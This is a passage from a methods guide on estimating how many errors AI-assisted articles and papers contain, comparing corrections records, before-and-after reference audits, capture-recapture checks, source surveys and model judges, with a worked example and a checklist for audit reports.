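Planted errors are a poor way to measure the odds ratio for this pair, because the auditor would have to send people false statements about themselves. The auditor can instead calculate the result for several plausible ratios. In the example, an odds ratio of 0.5 gives four missed errors among the claims that both could judge, and a ratio of 3 gives 24, so the total number of errors in those claims is between 36 and 56.

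## What corrections records and before-and-after comparisons show

The methods described so far all require someone to check the text again. Corrections records take almost no effort to collect, but they leave out most errors. Maier's study of ten US newspapers shows how many errors are lost at each step on the way to a published correction.

### From error to correction

Few of the 1,220 flawed stories in Maier's study got as far as a correction:

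| Step | Stories | Share of flawed stories |
|---|---|---|
| The source found an objective error | 1,220 | 100% |
| The source told the newspaper | 130 | 11% |
| The newspaper corrected the story after that complaint | 4 | 0.3% |
| The newspaper corrected the story without a complaint from that source | 19 | 1.6% |
| All corrected stories | 23 | 1.9% |

Improving only one of these steps would have achieved little. If every source had complained and the papers had responded as they did to the 130, the complaints would have led to about 38 corrections. If the papers had instead corrected all 130 stories that sources complained about, they would have corrected 149 stories in total, or 12% of the flawed ones.

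Some of the complaints may have been wrong. Maier assumed the sources were right about the facts, while the San Jose reporters in Tillinghast's study accepted fewer than half of the objective errors sources alleged. But even if half of the 130 complaints were unfounded, the papers corrected only four of 65 stories.

The corrected stories were probably not typical of the flawed ones. According to Newswatch, corrections seemed more likely when a story was on the front page, had many errors or had a very serious one, although 23 corrections were too few to be sure. An auditor who relies on a corrections page may therefore misjudge which errors are common.

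### Why the multiplier does not carry over

Maier found 53 flawed stories for every corrected one (1,220 / 23). Multiplying a newspaper's count of corrected stories by 53 would give only a rough estimate of its flawed stories. Even for these ten newspapers, the Wilson interval for the share of flawed stories corrected is 1.3% to 2.8%, which gives a multiplier of 36 to 79. Slate reports that no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. At a paper with that rate, the multiplier would be 24.

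For other newspapers, the result can be implausible. The New York Times published 3,200 corrections in 2004. Multiplying by 53 gives about 170,000 flawed stories, or 460 a day, which is probably more than the paper printed. In 1982 it averaged one correction a day, so the same multiplier gives 53 flawed stories a day, which is believable.

The right multiplier falls as a publisher gets better at finding and admitting errors. Suppose a site publishes 300 flawed articles a year and corrects 2% of them, or six. It then adds a complaints form to every page, and the correction rate rises to 10%, or 30 articles. An outsider using Maier's multiplier would conclude that the number of flawed articles had risen from about 320 to 1,600, although it was still 300.

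Corrections can also arrive long after the errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating back to 2004. As the Post reduced the backlog, anyone counting its corrections by month would have seen a surge that did not reflect that month's journalism. It is better to count each correction under the date of the article it corrects, and to leave out recent articles that have had little time to attract complaints.

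Online publishers sometimes fix or remove a faulty article without saying so, a practice that the journalist Craig Silverman calls "scrubbing". These errors don't appear on the corrections page, but an auditor can find some by comparing archived versions of the article.

The survey behind Maier's figures is more than 20 years old, and there may be no good modern replacement. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) reviewed the evidence and found little research on corrections in the digital age. A publisher can measure its own correction rate by auditing a random sample of old articles and checking how many of the flawed ones it had already corrected. But the same sample gives the error rate directly, so the publisher no longer needs a multiplier to estimate it. The correction rate is then mainly useful for judging how well the complaints process works.

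### AI-assisted texts that somebody checked again

In January 2023, news broke that the technology site CNET had been publishing financial explainers drafted by an AI tool. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said an editor with expertise in the topic would review and fact-check every article before publication, the trade magazine B&T reported. One explainer still implied that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, CNET began an internal audit after someone told it about substantial errors in one article. It corrected 41 of the 77 articles.

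The share of articles containing a false statement may be lower than 53%, because some corrections replaced phrases that resembled other publications' work, and others filled in company names or clarified vague wording. Guglielmo said only a small number of articles needed substantial correction. The 77 articles made up 1% of CNET's content, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. Without an equally thorough audit of the other 99%, nobody can tell whether the AI-written articles were unusually bad.

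Rosenbaum (2026) describes a similar case in *I wrote The Future of Truth*. Five days after his book about AI and truth was published in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation. Rosenbaum later found that 26 quotations did not hold up, including one that the journalist Kara Swisher had never said. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and he believes that it "fixed" some of the quotations during editing.

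The book had gone through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says dead links, false ID numbers and quotations without a source were easy to catch, while some errors that read smoothly survived. He has an interest in showing the errors were hard to spot, but his explanation is plausible and fits what the people misquoted in Wyoming said about the invented quotations.

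Neither case gives a pass-through rate, the share of errors present before a review stage that remain after it, because we don't know how many errors the editors removed. If Rosenbaum's editors had removed 26 other false quotations, the pass-through rate would be 50%. If they had removed 234, it would be 10%. A publisher could estimate the rate by keeping the unedited draft and having someone check a sample of it.

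In both cases one query led to a full check, which found many more errors. People therefore tend to find errors in batches, and a book with no known errors may be one that nobody has asked about.

### What lists of incidents can measure

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI mishaps in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. It covers "the main examples", and Tobitt asks readers to send in missing cases. The list is useful for learning what can go wrong. One entry, a New York Times quotation that was really an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views, is a good model for a planted error.

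A collection of known cases can't provide an error rate, because there is no count of the AI-assisted articles that had no known problem. The cases also differ in kind. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT against its rules, which does not mean that the articles contained errors. Editors caught some of the fake authors before publishing any of their work.

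Which cases get on the list also depends on how they are discovered. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of one columnist only when the name on an invoice did not match, and Wired had uncovered a fake freelance journalist in the same way. A staff reporter who used an invented statistic under their real name would not have given either publication that clue.

### Estimating errors from a change over time

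An auditor can sometimes estimate how many errors a new technology has added without identifying any particular one. The auditor runs the same imperfect check on texts from before and after the technology arrived, and treats the increase in failures as new errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* to estimate how many invented references language models have added to scientific papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025.

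The papers came from four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold preprints, which authors post without peer review, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, in biology, and in the social sciences respectively. PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers. The researchers looked for each reference in stages:

1. They searched for the title in two large databases of publications, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of references.
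2. They used a language model to discard references to news articles, reports and other non-academic documents, which left 2.33% unmatched. The model also re-extracted titles that software had garbled. Searching again with these titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.
3. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found the paper itself or consistent evidence that several other papers had cited the same title.

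Some references still had no match, and this was also true of papers written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of the older failures seem to have come from formatting problems and obscure publications. The researchers therefore used the unmatched rate in November 2022 as a baseline:

invented references = number of references × (unmatched rate now − baseline rate).

Suppose a month's papers contain a million references. If 0.7% are unmatched and the baseline is 0.3%, the estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.4%, or 4,000 invented references. The method does not identify which 4,000 of the 7,000 unmatched references are invented. The real calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals the papers cite, since references to some journals are harder to match than others.

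| Archive | Excess over baseline, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Almost two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random 10% of papers and evidently scaled up the result.

The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932 invented references in the four archives. The counts for September to December are projected from an exponential curve. Even if the numbers had stopped growing after August, those months would account for about 51,000 references, so at least a third of the total is a forecast. The data would better support a figure of "roughly 150,000".

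Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many real ones. The share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Looking only for obviously fake papers would therefore miss most of the affected ones.

### How many invented references pass a review

Zhao and colleagues also calculated two pass-through rates. For the first, they obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts reached 2.2%, several times the rate in the papers arXiv posted. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation.

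That is high, but arXiv's moderators are not trying to find invented references. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* explains that they often judge a submission by its title and abstract, and look more closely if these or an automatic screen raise suspicion. If the 78.8% applies to August 2025, they stopped about 900 invented references that month. If 2.2% of the references in the stopped manuscripts were invented, those manuscripts had about 41,000 references in total. The moderators thus kept out roughly 5% of all submitted references but 21% of the invented ones, presumably because manuscripts with invented references tend to have other faults too.

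The second rate concerns journals. The researchers started with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference, and found published versions of 2,241 of them in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references in these preprints remained in the published versions.

The 85.3% survival rate measures how often authors and journals leave invented references in papers that get published. It excludes rejected manuscripts, so it overstates the share of invented references that get past journals overall. Suppose authors submit manuscripts with 1,000 invented references, and journals reject the manuscripts that contain 600 of them. If 85.3% of the other 400 survive, 341 reach print, or 34% of the total. More than 5,000 of the 9,245 preprints had not appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025, but nobody knows how many of those had been rejected.

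Some evidence suggests that rejecting submissions keeps some fake references out of print. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, quotes a political science editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. It also reports that a commercial reference checker flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published papers. The company that sells the checker supplied this comparison, and some of the flags are false alarms. Authors can send a rejected manuscript to a less careful journal, so a fake reference caught by one journal may still be published in another.

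### Testing the baseline

The estimate assumes that without language models, the unmatched rate would have stayed where it was in late 2022. The rate had been fairly stable in all four archives since 2020, which gives this assumption some support. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security and found similar stability through 2024. The share of papers with an invalid citation was between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

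These figures also show why a baseline is necessary. The average for 2020–2024 was 0.89%, so more than half of the affected papers in 2025 would have been expected even if the rate had not changed. One invalid title, for a real paper about a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to a website whose "cite" button supplied the wrong title, which authors could have copied without using a language model.

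Counting every unmatched reference as invented would be a much worse mistake. When Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 flagged citations by hand, only about 740 (29%) were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, confirmed 30 invented references among 464 candidates (6%). In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, 5.1% of the flagged references were pure inventions, and 78.5% were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDF.

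Subtracting a baseline removes such false alarms only if they stay as common as they were in the baseline period. A small change in their frequency matters most where the estimated rate is low. If the ordinary failure rate had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, that rise would explain 37% of the excess in PubMed Central but only 5% in SSRN.

One possible cause of drift is that databases take time to list new publications. By the time of the study, a paper cited in a 2021 preprint had had four years to be listed, while a July 2025 paper cited in an August 2025 preprint may have had only weeks or months. This could make new references look invented. The Google Scholar search should find many of these papers, but perhaps not all.

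The mix of papers in an archive can also change. SSRN has recently received many papers from outside the social sciences, though Zhao and colleagues found the same rise when they excluded these. They estimated that 767 SSRN references from August 2025 were invented, a rate of 1.91%. This implies a total of about 40,000 references that month, only a tenth of SSRN's monthly average in the study. Many recent reference lists were probably still missing, and the papers that had them may not have been typical.

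The best test of the baseline is to check a sample of unmatched references by hand. The researchers took 100 from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025, and had eight students search for them without AI tools. In the example above, about 57% of the unmatched references should be invented (0.4 / 0.7). If the baseline had drifted upwards, the students would have found fewer invented references than the formula predicted. Their results were broadly consistent with the predictions, which makes a large drift unlikely, but with 100 references per archive the margin of error can be about ten percentage points.

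If the rise in invented references is real, language models are probably the main cause. arXiv subfields with more AI-written text had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers with more AI-written text. Increased output from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers, could also have contributed, but paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap. The method cannot show that a language model wrote any particular reference.

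A comparison group makes this kind of estimate more convincing. Suppose a newsroom gives its business desk an AI tool, and audits before and after show that the desk's share of wrong claims rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. Over the same period, the share rose from 2.0% to 2.4% on the sports desk, which did not get the tool. If the two desks would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the tool accounts for the difference between the two increases, which is 1.1 percentage points.

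Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The researchers excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title. They also accepted titles that several other papers had cited, so an invented reference counts as real once enough authors copy it. Papers that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists have become much more common on Google Scholar since 2024, which suggests this problem is growing.

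A title search cannot detect real papers cited for claims they do not support, which is its largest omission. In the medical journals that Baethge and Jergas reviewed, 8% of quotations had a major error of this general kind, about 30 times the rate of invented references in PubMed Central.

### Why other counts differ

Several other teams counted invented references in 2026, mostly by trying to identify each one. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the Lancet, reported an audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three language technology conferences, where the number of papers with invented references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked papers from four computing conferences, including NeurIPS and USENIX Security.

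| Count | Papers from 2025 | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5%, with at least two each |

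The methods differ as well as the fields. Topaz and colleagues used the same archive as Zhao and colleagues and found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August.

Much of this gap probably comes from the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues did not check because they lacked a PubMed ID. A paper that does not exist has no ID, so most invented references may have been in this excluded group, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). If all the invented references in the higher estimate were there, they would make up only slightly more than 1% of the group, which is believable. Topaz and colleagues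 measured their system's precision (91%) but not its recall.

They found 4,046 invented references. Retraction Watch gives the number as 4,406, an example of an objective error that editors can easily miss.

The results for USENIX Security are harder to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found only 11 papers with an invalid citation in six years of the conference, which averaged about 320 papers a year. If one in 20 papers had at least two invented references in 2025, that would be about 16 papers in that year alone. Part of the difference may be that Russinovich and colleagues also counted real titles with largely wrong author lists, while Xu and colleagues compared only titles.

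False alarms could explain some of it too. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues built, on 104 references. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The conference audit used a stricter definition and a second web search, so its precision should be higher. Still, its 5% figure would be more convincing with a published hand check of a random sample.

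The hand-checked counts are more likely to be too low. Sakai and colleagues considered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences. Naddaf and Quill examined the 100 most suspicious of some 4,000 publications and confirmed that 65 had an invalid reference, but several hundred others also carried some risk. From the 65, they estimated that more than 110,000 publications worldwide were affected in 2025. Their estimate is close to Zhao and colleagues' figure of 146,932 only by coincidence, because it counts publications of all kinds, while Zhao and colleagues counted references in four archives.

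Counts of published papers with non-existent references also depend on when someone checks. Badalova and Mayr note that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found such references in more than 100 accepted papers during a final check. If authors fix these before publication, a later audit will find fewer of them, even when authors use AI as carelessly as before.

Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with invented references when Topaz and colleagues carried out their audit in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch. That is close to the share of flawed newspaper stories that went uncorrected in Maier's study, although some of the papers were only weeks old. Two former medical journal editors want publishers to retract every paper with an invented reference, while Topaz thinks a correction may be enough when the reference is incidental.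 If publishers adopted the stricter policy, retractions could rise sharply even if the number of invented references stayed the same.

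## Comparing the methods on one set of articles

Imagine a publisher with 2,000 AI-assisted articles, each containing 20 checkable claims. Of the 40,000 claims, 1,200 (3%) were wrong at publication. All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real publisher would not know the true number of errors.

An auditor draws 100 articles at random. Thirty-five of them contain errors, for a total of 60. The sample's error rate matches the site's, which would seldom happen in practice.

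### Five ways to estimate the errors

Checker A compares the sampled claims with their source documents and finds 42 errors. The site has 20 times as many articles as the sample, so the estimate for the whole site is 840 errors. We can't tell from A's count alone how far this estimate is from the true number.

The auditor therefore gives A copies of articles with 50 planted errors. A finds 35, a recall of 70%, which raises the estimate to 840 / 0.70, or 1,200. With a design effect of 2.9, and assuming A's recall is exactly 70%, the textbook 95% interval is about 590 to 1,810, and the Wilson formula gives 720 to 1,980. Allowing for the uncertainty in a recall measured on only 50 errors widens the textbook interval only slightly, to about 550 to 1,850, because most of the uncertainty comes from having read only 100 articles. A badly chosen set of planted errors could distort the estimate more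 than having only 50 of them does. If they had been too easy and A had found 45, the estimate would have been about 930.

Checker B reads the same 100 articles without seeing A's list and finds 36 errors, 30 of which A also found. Pólya's formula gives 42 × 36 / 30, or 50.4 errors in the sample, and about 1,010 on the site. The two lists contain 48 different errors, so the formula implies that both checkers missed only two or three. They actually missed 12. The estimate is too low because the checks are dependent, with an odds ratio of 30 × 12 / (12 × 6), or 5. The 95% interval from Chapman's version of the formula is 48 to 54 errors in the sample, which excludes the true number, 60, because the interval allows for chance but not for dependence.

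The auditor also sends each article to one person named in it. Sixty reply, 24 allege an error, and the auditor upholds 15 of these. Between 15% and 55% of the articles therefore have an error, depending on what the 40 people who did not reply would have reported. The true share is 35%. In a real survey, even the upper limit could be too low, since the people who replied may have overlooked errors.

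The publisher has corrected 60 articles, with one error each. Multiplying by 53, the ratio of flawed to corrected stories in Maier's study of US newspapers, gives about 3,180 flawed articles, which is more than the site has published. If 35% of the site's articles are flawed, the publisher has corrected 60 of 700 flawed articles, and the right multiplier is about 12.

The hours in this table assume that checking a claim takes six minutes. The times for the other tasks are rough guesses.

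| Method | Result | Unit | Main blind spot | Likely bias | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A alone | 840 | Errors | Whatever A overlooks | Too low | 200 |
| Checker A, adjusted for recall | 1,200 | Errors | Types of error nobody planted | Too low if planted errors are easier than natural ones | 275 |
| Overlap between A and B | 1,010 | Errors | Errors that are hard for both | Too low | 400 |
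| Source survey | 15% to 55% | Articles | Silent sources, and facts the source doesn't know | Could be either | 80 |
| Corrections record | At least 60 | Errors | Errors nobody reported | Far too low | 2 |
| Corrections × 53 | 3,180 | Articles | Differences between publishers | Could be either, here far too high | 2 |

An auditor who didn't know the true number of errors could still tell that two of these estimates are probably too low. A and B together found 48 errors, which scales up to 960, already more than the estimate of 840. The overlap estimate of 1,010 is probably low because two people reading the same documents tend to miss the same errors. That leaves 1,200 as the best estimate.

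Subtracting the 60 corrected errors leaves 1,140 that nobody caught, or 2.85% of claims, with an interval of about 530 to 1,750. This works only if A checked the articles as first published, since the current versions no longer contain the corrected errors. It also requires that the publisher has not ignored other valid complaints.

### Studies that compared methods

No published study seems to have applied all of these methods to the same AI-assisted articles. In journalism, few studies have used even two, as the Irish study did when it paired a source survey with a separate fact-check. Other fields have more evidence.

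The closest parallel to comparing an audit with a corrections record comes from Dutch hospitals. Doctors reviewed 5,375 patient records and identified 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care and not by the illness. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) looked for the same events in the hospitals' incident reports, complaints and legal claims, and found 18, or 3.6%.

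The hospitals had 422 reports about patients in the sample, but only 23 described one of the adverse events. Those 23 reports covered 18 events. Staff had reported ten of them and patients or their relatives nine, with one event on both lists. Pólya's formula gives an estimate of 90 events from these lists, less than a fifth of the number the doctors found. The reported events were not clearly more severe or more preventable than the rest, although 18 is too few to rule out a difference. A publisher therefore can't assume that complaints will reveal its worst errors.

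Comparisons between hospitals give similar results. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, cites 0.95 errors per patient per day when researchers watched staff at work, and as few as 0.02 when they relied on voluntary reports. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the hospitals. Reports can also misrepresent which errors are common. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of incident reports but 16% of the problems that reviewers found in the charts of patients who had died.

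Tests with planted errors may disagree with tests on natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studied a system that scores answers a language model has written from a database, then decides whether to show or withhold them. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the checks that used a second model led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of them. But it withheld only 43.7% of the answers that the language model itself had got wrong. An auditor who assumed that the system caught 80% of wrong answers would have estimated little more than half of their real number. The system also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so it could barely tell right from wrong. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers planted the failures that each check was meant to catch. Software engineers have long suspected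 the same problem. Briand and colleagues cite John Musa, an expert on software reliability, who argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

Automatic checkers can disagree widely about the same claims. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, at least one of the two verifiers marked 31.1% of the Reddit claims as unsupported, but only 8.7% were marked by both. Yet both found the highest rate in answers about finance. One marked 37.5% of the claims in those answers, compared with 28.8% overall, and the other marked 13.5%, compared with 11.0% overall. Comparisons between topics may therefore be more reliable than the rates themselves, if a checker makes mistakes about equally often in each topic.

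Agreement between different kinds of methods can be good evidence that a claim is right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used a rule-based program and a language model to try to trace the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the underlying results. People could trace 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted. But the program alone accepted only about half of the numbers that people could trace, so counting the rest as errors would have been a serious mistake.

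Even repeating the same method can change the count. In the first round of annotation for *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people marked 2.7 times as many errors in translations as automatic systems did. When people then reviewed existing annotations, they added more errors than they removed, even when the annotations were their own. The added marks may not all be right, but the result suggests that an audit with a single reading usually undercounts errors.

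### Tracing a disagreement

When two methods give different answers, the auditor can look for an explanation in their definitions, coverage and recall, and in chance, in roughly that order. Definitions come first because comparing the recall of two checkers makes little sense if they were looking for different things.

Different definitions of an error explain part of the gap in the example. Of the 60 sources who replied, 40% allege an error, but only 25% allege one that the auditor upholds. The unit used to count errors can matter as much as the definition. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, a study of prescribing errors, the rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication, because one wrong medication made the whole day count as wrong. Similarly, the error rate per article is higher than the rate per claim when one wrong claim makes the whole article count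 as wrong.

The definition of an error makes an extreme difference in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which audited 20,092 claims in an encyclopedia that language models write from memory. The share of claims it could confirm fell from 94% to 56% on pages further from the starting topics, because outside sources such as Wikipedia covered fewer of those topics. The share it could show to be false stayed below 2%. On the most distant pages, the error rate is therefore below 2% if only claims shown to be false count as errors, but 44% if all unconfirmed claims count.

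Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual errors. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes in published AI papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined, their checker rated 76 as potentially substantive and people rated 86 that way. Only 62 mistakes received that rating from both. The remedy is to reclassify both methods' original findings under one written rule, count them in the same unit, and compare individual errors as well as totals.

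Coverage is the set of texts and claims that a method could have judged. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* includes 56 studies that checked hospitals' administrative data against patients' charts. In 24 of them, the researchers read only charts that the data had already flagged. Such a study can count false alarms but can't find the cases that the data missed.

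In the example, a fair comparison between the audit and the survey should likewise leave out complaints that sources proved with private e-mails, because checker A never saw those e-mails.

If a gap remains, the auditor can measure recall by giving both checkers the same planted errors. The results could explain why the overlap estimate in the example is lower than the adjusted audit. If A's and B's results on the planted errors have an odds ratio of 5, the auditor multiplies the 2.4 missed errors by 5 to get 12. Adding the 48 that A and B found gives 60 errors in the sample and 1,200 on the site, so the two estimates agree. It also helps to ask each checker why they missed the errors that only the other found. For instance, B may not have known where to look for a court filing.

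The test for chance depends on whether the methods used the same articles. A and B did, so the choice of articles affected both equally, and their separate intervals are of little use for judging the difference between them. The test instead compares the 12 errors that A found and B missed with the six that B found and A missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 24% of the time, so B may be as good as A. Chance has a much larger effect when two auditors each draw their own 100 articles. Their estimates, adjusted for recall, could easily differ by several hundred errors, but would differ by more than about 860 in only one case in 20.

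### Choosing methods for a budget

With a small budget, checking whole articles is a poor way to estimate the total. Checking five random claims from each of 200 articles takes about 100 hours, half as long as checking all 20 claims from each of 100 articles. The two intervals would be nearly the same width because the effective sample sizes are 714 and 690. Opening twice as many articles would use up some of the time saved.

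The next 75 hours should go to planted errors rather than a larger sample. The auditor also needs the corrections record to separate errors the publisher knows about from the rest, but this cheap source can't replace the audit. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* describes the same trade-off in hospitals, where voluntary reporting is cheap but can't produce a reliable total. Direct surveillance and computerised methods have detected up to eight times as many events, but direct surveillance is laborious and expensive.

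A second checker helps more with finding errors than with estimating how many remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment in which two software inspectors worked significantly better than one, but four were little better than two. A publisher that only wants to correct its articles can therefore stop at two checkers. But in the tests on NASA documents, capture-recapture estimates of the remaining errors were unreliable with fewer than four inspectors.

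With a larger budget, a language model can read all 40,000 claims, but whether this saves human work depends on what people then check. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 pairs. They compared checking a random sample of answers by hand with using human checks to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity and then correcting its results. Using a judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairs, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as a judge would have taken four times as many human checks as a random sample.

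Running the judge also costs money, which changes the comparison slightly. For the six successful pairs, using the judge saved money only if each human check cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. At $5 per check, it would have saved money in five of the six.

The invented publisher would probably be in the unsuccessful group. Suppose a model catches 80% of wrong claims and passes 97% of right ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, correcting for the model's sensitivity and specificity would take about 1.8 times as many human checks as a plain random sample. That figure is idealised and leaves out the work of finding enough wrong claims to measure sensitivity.

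The same model can greatly reduce the number of human checks if people instead check random samples of the claims it flagged and the claims it passed. It would flag about 5% of the claims, and these would contain 80% of the errors. If about a quarter of the checks went to flagged claims and the rest to passed ones, the auditor would need about a third as many checks as with a plain random sample. This design works better because people measure the error rate in each group directly, so the auditor doesn't have to infer the error rate from the model's average performance.

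The money this saves could pay for a source survey with telephone follow-up, since checking documents will not reveal an invented interview. The publisher should also repeat the human checks when it changes its writing tool. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a model judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one AI system to another, because they can depend on what the judge reads. A checker that works well on the old tool's errors may therefore miss more of the errors the new tool makes.

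### What an audit report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge an audit:

- The texts from which the auditor drew the sample, how many there were, and how the auditor decided which were AI-assisted.
- The method of selection, the number of articles and claims in the sample, and how many claims nobody could check.
- The version of each article that the checkers read, and when they read it.
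- The rules for splitting text into claims and for deciding what counts as an error. False claims and unsupported claims need separate counts, as do minor and serious errors.
- Who checked the claims, what evidence they had, whether they knew which articles were AI-assisted, and whether they had an interest in the result. If a language model did some of the checking, the report should give its exact version and instructions.
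- The number of errors that the checkers reported and the number that someone else confirmed. If two people checked the same claims, the report should say how many errors each found alone and how many both found.
- How the auditor measured recall, with the number of planted errors of each type and the number found. It also matters whether people confirmed that the planted errors were real. Litvak concedes that nobody checked all 100 errors in that test by hand.
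- For a source survey, the numbers of people contacted, replies, alleged errors and upheld errors, and the limits that allow for silent sources.
- The raw count next to the adjusted estimate, with every step between them.
- An interval that allows for errors clustering in articles and for uncertainty about the checkers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an interval should reflect the uncertainty in both the text under test and the smaller set of examples used to measure the judge. If that smaller set came from a different kind of text, a range of possible rates is more honest than a single figure.
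- The number of errors that the publisher had already corrected or heard about, so that readers can tell all errors from undetected ones.
- The kinds of error that the audit could not have found.
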